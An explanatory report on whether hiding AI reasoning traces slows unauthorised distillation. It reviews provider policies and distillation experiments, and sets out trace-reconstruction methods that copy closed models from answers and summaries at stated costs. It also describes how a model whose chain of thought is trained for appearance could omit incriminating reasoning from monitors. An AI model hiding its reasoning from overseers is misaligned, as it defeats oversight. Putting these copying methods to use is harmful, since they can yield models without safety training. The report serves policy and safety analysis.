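# Does hiding AI reasoning traces slow the spread of dangerous capabilities through distillation?

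## What are reasoning traces, and why do AI companies hide them?

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that an AI model writes while it works out an answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading American developers, all withhold this text from their customers, who see the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning, but also pay for the hidden text. The companies have given several reasons for this since 2024. OpenAI now cites safety as one reason, arguing that an outsider could use the full text to train another model cheaply, and that the new model might have the original's skill at, say, breaking into computers but not its refusals. Whether hiding the text does much to slow that kind of spread is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one model learns from another.

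### Models, traces and students

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back without giving the customer the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and retrain it, even to remove its safeguards.

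This report often refers to two kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on example texts. At each position in a text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a problem, something scores the attempt (a program that checks the answer, for instance), and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. This doesn't require example texts to imitate.

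OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, the first well-known reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, describes how this training taught the model to correct its own mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones and switch approach when the current one was failing. o1 does all of this in text before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

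That text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Take a small problem: find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. An invented trace for it might run like this:

> I'll factor 462 first: 462 = 2 × 231 and 231 = 3 × 77, so 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071 is odd, and its digits add up to 9, so it's 9 × 119. 119 is prime, so the only shared factor is 3. Wait, 119 = 7 × 17, so 7 is shared too, and the answer is 21, not 3. I'll check by division: 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147, 462 − 3 × 147 = 21, and 147 = 7 × 21, so 21 is right.

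In place of the trace, a provider may show a reasoning summary, a short account that here could be "Factored both numbers, then confirmed the result by repeated division." The answer is "The greatest common divisor is 21." Only the trace includes the mistake and its correction. Summaries vary in how much they omit. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, uses the same problem, and its sample summary includes all three divisions. Readers of the summary miss very little when the problem is this small. They can miss far more on hard problems because, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

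Distillation means training one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has produced. Most distillation is routine. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which turned its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. The word also covers using a strong model to write practice examples or to check another model's answers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that when training involves several such steps, it is harder to tell how much any one teacher contributed to the finished student.

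Adversarial distillation is distilling a teacher model without its owner's permission. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, explains that a company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activity, or on the full set of probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. An outsider often has only the outputs, so choosing which outputs to show is one of the few ways the owner can limit the quality of an outsider's training material.

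### What a customer receives today

None of the three companies returns the full trace through its API. They return broadly similar output instead, though their defaults differ. Google documents the details for its Gemini models in *Gemini thinking*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning summary | On request; the newest models may require the customer to verify its organisation first | On request for newer models, by default on some older ones | On request |
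| Count of reasoning tokens | Exact figure | Part of the total output count | Exact figure |
| Encrypted block | When OpenAI does not store the conversation | With each block of reasoning | With each reasoning step |

All three bill for the full trace, including the tokens the customer never sees.

The encrypted block preserves a model's reasoning between requests. A model working on a long job often stops to use a tool, such as a search engine or a code editor, and needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes. Either the company stores that reasoning, or the customer keeps an encrypted copy and sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's servers then decrypt the copy and return the original reasoning to the model. The full trace therefore leaves the company's servers, but in a form the customer cannot read.

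OpenAI and Anthropic set conditions on reusing these blocks. OpenAI discards the sealed reasoning if the customer switches to a different model family or a less capable model, or if the block appears under another organisation. With its latest models, it also does so if the customer has rewritten an earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI describes this removal as one of its safeguards against distillation. Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summaries, and several of its recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

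### How concealment spread

OpenAI hid the traces from the start. When it announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it said that users would see a model-written summary instead of the raw text. Developers noticed at once that they were paying for tokens they could not read. Willison called this a frustrating detail in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

Hiding traces was not yet an industry norm in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek used R1 to build a set of about 800,000 training examples, full of long worked solutions with false starts and self-corrections, and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then used the examples for plain supervised fine-tuning of existing open models from two other developers, ranging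 from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. These models got no reinforcement learning from DeepSeek. The work showed that reasoning traces were worth copying and how to train other models on them.

Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, also returned its full reasoning through the API. The Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, instead returned a summary and put the complete trace in an encrypted field, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which resells Claude. Google was already offering "thought summaries", according to an edition of its *Gemini thinking* from the same month. Anthropic kept selling Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a while. Its *Extended thinking* documentation still listed the model as supported, though deprecated, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025.

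Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary of their reasoning by default, with the first few lines more detailed than the rest. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, they return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for the summary, which any customer can do. Anthropic gives speed, not protection against copying, as the main benefit of leaving the summary out, because the visible answer starts to arrive sooner.

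### The reasons companies give

The longest argument in OpenAI's 2024 announcement concerns monitoring rather than rivals. If a trace is an accurate and readable record of how a model reached its answer, the developer can search it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This only works if the model writes freely. If users could read every raw trace, the developer would have a strong motive to train the model to keep its traces polite and compliant. A model trained that way might learn to leave out the incriminating parts while behaving just as before. Hiding the traces from users removes that motive.

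This argument is reasonable but narrow. The decision not to train on the trace protects the monitoring, and hiding the trace only makes that decision easier to keep. The argument does not require hiding traces from outside auditors, for example, and it would apply equally if nobody practised distillation.

The second reason follows from the first, because a trace that nobody has trained to be presentable may contain text the company does not want to publish. OpenAI said it did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought". OpenAI's September 2026 post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also points out that extracting a trace can reveal information withheld from the final answer. For example, a model could write down a hazardous detail while working and then leave it out of its reply. The danger here is that a person might read that detail, with no student model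 involved, and a filter that removed the hazardous passages could deal with much of it.

Competition is another reason to hide traces. In 2024, OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed, along with user experience, but did not elaborate. By April 2026, all three companies had reported Chinese firms collecting their models' outputs for training, as Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate's judiciary committee.

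Companies added preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities to their public case for hiding traces later. The o1 announcement's passage on hiding traces does not mention it. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* described summaries as a way of "preventing misuse", without specifying which misuse, and the company's current documentation keeps the phrase. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief says more explicitly that a copy may reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, explicitly presents distillation as a safety issue and singles out protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety. Critics such as O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, object that users lose an early sign that an automated process is going wrong.

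The order of events and the breadth of the policy both fit the view that the companies are using safety to justify a commercial decision. A company worried only about weapons and hacking could hide the traces on those subjects and publish the ones about arithmetic, but none of the three does. Safety concerns could also explain the breadth, however. The Frontier Model Forum lists general reasoning among the skills that malicious actors try to copy, because it helps with unfamiliar tasks of every kind. If that is right, even a trace about arithmetic may not be harmless. And even if the companies hide traces to protect their revenue, doing so could still slow the spread of dangerous skills.

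In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps customers, but it also moves some of what a student model could have learned from the trace into the visible answer.

### What has to hold for concealment to work

In this report, nonproliferation means making it slower or more expensive for people to acquire a dangerous capability they don't yet have. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause mass harm, such as the ability to develop cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. The definition doesn't require permanent prevention because few security measures would achieve it.

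Suppose a group could reach a given capability in *T* months if it could freely read a teacher model's traces, and its fastest route without them takes *U* months. Hiding the traces delays the group by *U* − *T* months if that number is positive, and not at all otherwise. For example, a hypothetical group that needs six months with traces and nine with answers alone is delayed by three months. If an equally capable open-weight model comes out in month seven and the group can use it at once, the delay shrinks to one month. The same subtraction can be used to compare financial costs. *U* will differ greatly between a state-backed laboratory and a handful of criminals, so no single figure can describe the policy's effect.

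For the delay to be worth having, four things must be true.

1. Traces must teach a student substantially more than the answers and summaries that remain visible. If a student learns nearly as much from those, or if someone can write a serviceable trace by working backwards from them, *U* is barely larger than *T*.

2. The traces must stay hidden. The leak need not be total, because a student trains on a sample of the teacher's work. What counts is whether an outsider can collect enough of the right traces at a tolerable price.

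3. There must be no equally good source elsewhere. A published model of similar skill that shows its reasoning would do, and so would stolen weights or a group's own reinforcement learning. Concealment by three companies has no effect on what a fourth one releases.

4. The capability that concealment holds back must be a dangerous one. A student that gets better at contest mathematics is a commercial problem for the teacher's owner, and perhaps nothing more. Distillation can be selective, since whoever picks the prompts also picks the skills, as CNAS notes, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that students may keep strong coding ability while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training. Those are grounds for concern about cyberattacks in particular. They do not establish that the extra learning a trace provides carries over to the skills an attacker needs, or that it does so equally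 for software and for biology, where part of the work happens in a laboratory.

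## Why do students learn so much from visible reasoning traces?

A reasoning trace shows a student model how to get from a question to an answer in small steps it can learn to imitate. In 2025, several research groups found that fine-tuning on traces could turn an ordinary open-weight model into a strong reasoner, in one case with less than half an hour of training. Later experiments have narrowed down what students learn from traces and which students can use it.

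### The loss with and without a trace

Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how badly the student predicts the example text. Call the question *x*, the teacher's trace *r* and its answer *y*, and write *p* for the probability that the student gives to a piece of text, given what comes before it. A developer who has both the trace and the answer minimises

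> loss with trace = −log *p*(*r* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

while a developer who has only the answer minimises

> loss on answer alone = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the loss with the trace as the usual objective in this field. Each term in the loss is a sum with one entry per token, so a trace of 5,000 tokens adds 5,000 entries.

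The trace also changes what the student learns from the answer. Without a trace, the student has to learn to go straight from the question to the answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it may be unable to do this on a hard problem, and training then teaches it little beyond memorising and guessing. With a trace, each step needs only a little computation given the steps before it. The student also learns to write its own traces, so it does more computation on new questions.

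A reasoning trace can give a student model many more tokens to learn from than the answer alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics contests. GPT-4o, which writes out its solution directly, averaged 711. If a teacher's visible answer is a worked solution of about that length, adding a trace like R1's gives the student about thirteen times as many tokens. The ratio is in the thousands if the visible answer is only a number.

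Most of the tokens in a trace are easy to predict, so a student doesn't learn thirteen times as much from thirteen times the tokens. In the invented trace about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a competent student hardly needs to be taught what follows "1071 − 2 × 462 =". If it already gives the right token a probability of 99%, that token adds 0.01 to the loss, and further training can lower the loss on it by at most that much. The "Wait" just before the correction of the mistake about 119 is much harder to predict. If the student gives it a probability of 5%, it adds 3.0 to the loss, as much as 300 of the easy tokens.

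Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found evidence that hard tokens, those to which the student assigns low probability, matter. They compared the usual loss with a variant that gives these tokens less weight. The variant did better on simple worked solutions averaging 426 tokens, but much worse on traces averaging 9,062 tokens, in which the teacher often expresses doubt and changes its approach. With the usual loss, those long traces produced the best students.

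The reasoning steps also have to be coherent. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to carry out tasks on websites from a teacher's full reasoning and actions completed 41.5% of its test tasks, while one that saw only the actions completed 33.6%. Training on truncated reasoning was worse than training on actions alone. Students completed 31.0% of the tasks when the researchers cut each block of reasoning off after 500 characters, and 26.8% when they cut it off after 250.

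### The experiments that established the effect

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on its 800,000 examples from R1. On the 2024 AIME, the student with 7 billion weights (7B) scored 55.5% and the 32B student scored 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

DeepSeek then tested whether the student needed a teacher. Instead of distilling R1 into the 32B model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, it trained that model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. This version scored 47.0%, well below the distilled one, and also did worse on every other test that DeepSeek reported. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, but an outsider who copies the finished model doesn't pay that cost either. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that distillation did better, even with only a small number of examples. It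 suggests this is because the distilled model had learned to try a problem from several angles and to monitor its own progress.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student may need very little data. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them while Google's API still returned that model's traces. They then chose 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, about 4.7 million tokens in all. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-following version of the same 32B model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips and raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, or 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The teacher scored 60.0%.

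Using all 59,000 examples took over fifty times as much computing, and the student solved one more of the exam's 30 problems. The choice of examples and the choice of teacher both mattered more than the number of examples. A student trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random scored only 36.7%. A week after releasing s1, the group replaced the Gemini traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions, and the student's score on the newer 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Traces from Claude 3.7 produced a worse student than R1's did.

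In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied how much a smaller student could gain from more data. They ran over 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, answers and teachers, most of them with 31,600 examples, and then trained a 7B model on 1.2 million. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's 7B student. In their tests, scores kept rising as the training set grew from 316 examples to 31,600. Their two earlier 7B models, trained on 114,000 and 1 million examples, scored 25.3% and 38.7% on the same exam. The final model used only a fifth more data than the second, so most of its gain over that model must have come from better questions and a better teacher.

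The table gives the main results as percentages. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The s1 rows leave out the extra gain from forcing longer reasoning.

| Student | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No further training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
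| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1 (32B) | 1,000 Gemini examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 (32B) | The same questions with R1's traces | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 R1 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 800,000 R1 examples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| OpenThinker3 (7B) | 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

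Small differences between rows mean little, because one AIME problem is worth more than three points and laboratories test models differently. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's 32B student at 58.3% on AIME 2024 in a later table, 14 points below DeepSeek's own figure. By that lower figure, training on 1,000 R1 traces worked about as well as training on 800,000. Guha and colleagues claim a 20.5-point lead over DeepSeek's 7B student on GPQA Diamond, but they measured that student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Such discrepancies are much too small to explain how much a 32B model improves after distillation.

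These experiments show that distillation with traces works, but not how much of the gain comes from the traces, because none included a matching student trained only on the teacher's answers.

### Wrong traces still teach

DeepSeek filtered for correctness, which was common practice at the time, but later work suggests that this was largely unnecessary. Muennighoff and colleagues left wrong solutions in, and only 53.6% of their 1,000 examples were correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers and found none that clearly beat keeping everything.

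In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged traces to see which parts mattered. They started from 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, and trained the same 32B student on each damaged version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained student) | 56.7 |
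| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |

A student could learn from traces full of bad arithmetic, but gained nothing from correct steps in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues also found that newer models can learn from wrong traces alone. Their students reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct traces, with similar results in science and coding. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers two reasons. A trace with a wrong final answer usually contains many sound steps, and text written by a model resembles what the student would write, which makes it easier to learn from than human solutions.

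In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch on traces unrelated to the problems they were paired with. These models did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and both did better than models trained only on solutions. That would mean the extra text helps whatever its content. But these were formal problems that a solver could check, and the models had no earlier training in language. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to what someone copying a commercial model would do, shuffled steps were useless to the pretrained student.

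Whoever collects traces doesn't have to check them. This matters for concealment, most of all on problems where checking an answer is slow or expensive.

### Small students and strong teachers

Small students can learn less from long reasoning traces than from short solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models, ranging from 0.5B to 70B, on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. Each student learned either from long traces with a lot of self-correction or from short, direct solutions. A 1.5B student averaged 27.0% after the long traces and 34.2% after the short solutions. At 7B the long traces gave slightly better results, and at 32B the averages were 73.0% with long traces and 59.3% with short solutions. Teacher size had a similar effect. The smallest student scored 3.5 points lower with a 72B teacher than with a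 3B one, while a 7B student scored 6.6 points higher.

The likely cause is that a small student can't follow the steps. A 1.5B model that specialised in mathematics suffered much less than a general one of the same size, which led the researchers to suspect that a lack of subject knowledge was to blame. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) argues more generally that a trace must contain the reasoning and present it in a form that the particular student can learn. A model with higher test scores can therefore be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

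Newer work mostly supports this kind of limit. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) found that small students barely moved towards their teacher, while a 7B student moved towards it with either of two selections of training data. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), published in November, still lists as established the finding that small students learn better from short solutions.

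Kajitsuka and colleagues are more sceptical. They repeated Li, Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments but also compared the distilled students with the student before distillation, which the original study had not done. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the original study was mostly comparing how much worse the students became. They then tested 15 reasoning tasks on which the students had plenty to learn, and distillation usually helped. When one teacher was much better than another, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of the stronger teacher's advantage came from solving more of the problems, which gave its students more examples to learn from.

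Both s1 and those mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions and had probably seen a lot of worked mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues chose questions that their student mostly couldn't solve, and it improved a great deal, while Kajitsuka and colleagues used a standard training set and their students mostly got worse. Training on traces doesn't automatically improve a model, and someone copying a teacher has to choose the questions carefully.

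More data can also make up for a student's small size. DeepSeek's 1.5B model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score, after training on about a hundred times as many examples as Li, Yue and colleagues used. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that a 3B student did better with a mix of one part long traces to four parts short solutions than with either alone. So the limit affects people who must use both a very small model and a small sample, and it mostly disappears from about 7B upwards.

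### Does a trace add ability or draw it out?

Muennighoff and colleagues think 1,000 examples are enough to get a model to reason because fine-tuning only "activates" an ability the model already has. Its original training covers trillions of tokens, including a great deal of reasoning.

Several results fit this. Li, Cao and colleagues got the same improvement when they updated fewer than 5% of the student's parameters, a method that usually does poorly when a model has to absorb new facts. Yu and colleagues trained 8B and 14B models only on problems the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and the models improved on other tests almost as much as they did after training on a random selection of problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of an untuned model's response could bring the model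 up to the level it reaches after reinforcement learning. However, distillation may do something different from reinforcement learning.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found evidence that distillation can teach a model new reasoning abilities as well as draw out existing ones. The study gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so if training only draws out an ability, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning did not take models beyond what their originals could reach with many attempts. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model stayed well above its original throughout, so it had apparently learned something new from R1.

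These findings are compatible if the two kinds of gain come from different parts of the training text. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that a student given only a teacher's reasoning patterns became more accurate, but that the range of problems it could solve grew only when the traces also contained new knowledge. s1's thousand examples can't contain much knowledge, so they probably drew out abilities the student already had. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples could have done that and also taught new knowledge.

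### Which tasks gain most

If traces mainly teach a way of working, they should help most on problems with many dependent steps and least where the student lacks facts. The scores support this. Fine-tuning on 1,000 traces raised s1's AIME score by 23 points but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, by less than 8. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a student on 17,000 R1 traces in mathematics and coding, and it gained 40 points on AIME but 8 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The science and coding scores both started near 49%, so both students had room to improve. The mathematics-heavy training data explains part of the gap for s1, but less of it for Li, Cao and colleagues' student, which was also trained on coding.

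DeepSeek's 1.5B student shows the same split more sharply. It easily beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics, but scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond to GPT-4o's 49.9%, and did about half as well on LiveCodeBench. Long reasoning can even reduce accuracy. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models inherit their teachers' habits of exploring and double-checking, along with a tendency to overthink. These habits help with puzzles that require searching many possibilities, but can make the student less accurate on MATH-500.

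Visible traces therefore help most when a student has about 7B parameters or more, already knows the subject, and needs a method for long problems. Using traces to supply missing knowledge takes far more examples. A student can learn the general method from any capable teacher that shows its reasoning, but a stronger teacher can still offer more. The s1 student scored much higher on AIME 2025 when trained on R1's traces, though no one has yet identified what made those traces better.

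## How much can a student learn from answers and summaries alone?

Customers of a commercial reasoning model can still train a student model on its answers and, often, summaries of its reasoning. To measure how much hiding the full traces limits the student, researchers have to train matching students on the visible text and on the full traces. The best-known experiments of 2025 did not make this comparison, but several groups did in 2026. Training directly on answers and summaries worked poorly and sometimes made students worse. But another model can expand the answers and summaries into plausible traces, and students learn a good deal from those.

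### Writing the missing trace

Trace reconstruction means writing a plausible reasoning trace from a visible answer, with or without a summary, to use as training text. In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, anyone who can factor small numbers could expand the answer, 21, and the one-line summary into these steps: 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, 1071 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 17, the shared factors are 3 and 7, and three divisions confirm the result. This version lacks the original trace's slip about 119 and its correction, but it still leads from the question to the answer in steps small enough for a student to imitate.

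The helper model that writes this text can be much weaker than the teacher, because following a known route is easier than finding one.

### The main controlled comparison

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, collected a teacher model's answers to 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic, then fine-tuned two student models on different versions of the text. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither of which is a reasoning model. One teacher was DeepSeek's R1, whose real traces are available for comparison. The other was GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller commercial model whose traces OpenAI hides.

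The helper had learned from an open-weight model how traces relate to answers and summaries. In the table, the strong helper learned from R1, and the weak helper, used in the more demanding version of the test, learned from DeepSeek's 1.5B student. That student scored 32.6% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from Indian engineering entrance exams, compared with 87.1% for R1 and 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Each cell gives the Qwen student's score and then the Llama student's, in percent.

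| Training text | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained students) | 71.2 / 42.1 | 28.3 / 16.6 | 28.9 / 13.1 |
| **Teacher: R1** | | | |
| Answers only | 61.0 / 44.0 | 21.6 / 17.2 | 25.4 / 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 / 45.8 | 24.0 / 18.2 | 25.6 / 11.7 |
| Reconstructed traces, weak helper | 71.8 / 50.2 | 36.3 / 24.2 | 30.9 / 8.8 |
| Real traces | 72.2 / 59.6 | 43.7 / 23.8 | 33.2 / 9.8 |
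| **Teacher: GPT-5.4 mini** | | | |
| Answers only | 68.4 / 13.0 | 27.6 / 6.3 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
| Summaries and answers | 19.8 / 16.4 | 1.6 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Reconstructed traces, weak helper | 73.2 / 48.3 | 31.6 / 16.8 | 25.6 / 10.2 |
| Reconstructed traces, strong helper | 76.0 / 52.4 | 43.7 / 19.9 | 28.9 / 10.0 |

Training on answers alone made the Qwen student worse on all three tests, whichever teacher wrote the answers. Li, Cao and colleagues saw the same effect when they deleted the steps from QwQ's traces and left only the written solutions. Qwen already writes out its working, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had optimised it for tests like MATH-500, so training on answers alone could weaken skills it already had.

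GPT-5.4 mini's summaries did far more damage, probably because they describe work without showing it carried out. Much of the sample that Zhang and colleagues print just announces that the model will compute one thing and then set up another. A student that imitates this may learn to announce steps and skip them. The Qwen student's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 28.9% to zero, and it seems more likely that the student stopped producing usable programs than that it forgot how to program.

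These collapses make training on reconstructed traces look more effective than it is. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues compare Llama's 52.4% on MATH-500 after training on reconstructed traces with its 16.4% after training on summaries and answers, a difference of 36 points. But Llama scored 42.1% before any of this training, so the reconstructed traces improved its score by only about 10 points. Qwen scored 71.2% without training, 68.4% after training on answers only, and 76.0% after training on the best reconstructed traces from GPT-5.4 mini.

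R1's real traces are a better basis for comparison. They helped most with Qwen on JEEBench, where they raised its score by 15.4 points, and Llama on MATH-500, where the gain was 17.5. Traces that the weak helper reconstructed from summaries and answers raised those scores by 8.0 and 8.1 points, about half as much. On JEEBench, Llama did as well with reconstructed traces as with real ones. Qwen's MATH-500 results are of little use for this comparison, since even R1's real traces raised its score by only one point.

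When the weak helper had R1's answers but not the summaries, the same two gains shrank to 1.4 and 2.7 points. A company that withheld its summaries as well as its traces would have left this outsider with very little. The strong helper depended less on the summaries. With GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone, it still brought the Qwen student to 41.6% on JEEBench, 2.1 points lower than with summaries.

### What the commercial teacher added

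It is hard to tell how much of that 41.6% came from GPT-5.4 mini. The strong helper had learned from R1's traces, so it could pass on R1's way of reasoning no matter which answer it was expanding. Anyone who has R1's traces can also train on them directly. The Qwen student scored 43.7% on JEEBench this way, the same as with the strong helper's reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini. Across two students and three tests, the reconstructed traces did better than R1's own traces twice (once by only 0.2 points), worse three times, and the same once.

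Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, so there was little extra capability to extract. They expect reconstruction to be most useful when the hidden teacher is much stronger than any open model. Their weak-helper results come closest to that case, and there the reconstructed traces worked better than the weak model's own traces in five of six comparisons. But the resulting students were not much better than untrained ones. Qwen gained 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 on JEEBench but lost 3.3 on LiveCodeBench. Llama gained 6.2 points on MATH-500 and almost nothing on JEEBench, and got worse at coding.

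Coding barely improved anywhere, and Llama got worse after every kind of training, including training on R1's real traces. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical style of the traces and a mismatch with the format the test requires. In a follow-up, Llama scored 51.2% on a set of short programming tasks when its coding examples contained only answers, and 20.7% when they also contained reconstructed traces.

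An outsider could recover some of the lost quality by asking the teacher more questions. With GPT-5.4 mini as teacher and the strong helper, the Qwen student scored 67.0% on MATH-500 after 5,000 questions and 80.8% after 15,000. The 10,000-question student scored 77.6% in this comparison and 76.0% in the main one, so a difference of a point or two means little. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173. At that rate, a collection as large as OpenThoughts' 1.2 million examples would cost about $21,000, though the total would be higher with a more expensive teacher that writes longer traces.

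Nobody needs this method to get a small model that is good at mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's freely available 1.5B student scored 81.4% on MATH-500, higher than any of their 7B and 8B students. DeepSeek had trained it on far more examples, most of them with real traces. The experiment therefore shows that visible text contains usable information about how to reason, but not that anyone can copy a leading model this way.

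### Answers without summaries, and students that already reason

In November, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported much better results from answers alone in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*. They trained their helper on several open-weight models at once, and it had to distinguish each model's real traces from imitations written for the same answer. They applied it to GPT-5.6-Luna, another OpenAI model whose traces are hidden, and trained an unrefined 1.5B student.

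| Training text for the 1.5B student | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| Luna's answers only | 42.8 | 23.4 |
| Traces reconstructed from Luna's answers | 51.8 | 29.8 |

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. Answers alone helped this student considerably, unlike Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student, probably because this one had no instruction training, so even a short worked solution taught it something new. Reconstruction added about 9 more points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH-500.

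Shen and colleagues also tried four open-weight teachers whose real traces they could use for comparison. On mathematics and science, students trained on reconstructed traces beat students trained on the real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. With DeepSeek's model as teacher, students scored 33.2% on MATH-500 with reconstructed traces and 23.0% with real ones. The reconstructions need not contain more than the originals to produce this result, because students of this size often do badly with long traces and a 4B helper may write text that suits them better. When Shen and colleagues reproduced Zhang and colleagues' method without summaries, its students scored between 13.4% and 17.0% on MATH-500, about the same as the untrained student, so results depend heavily on the helper.

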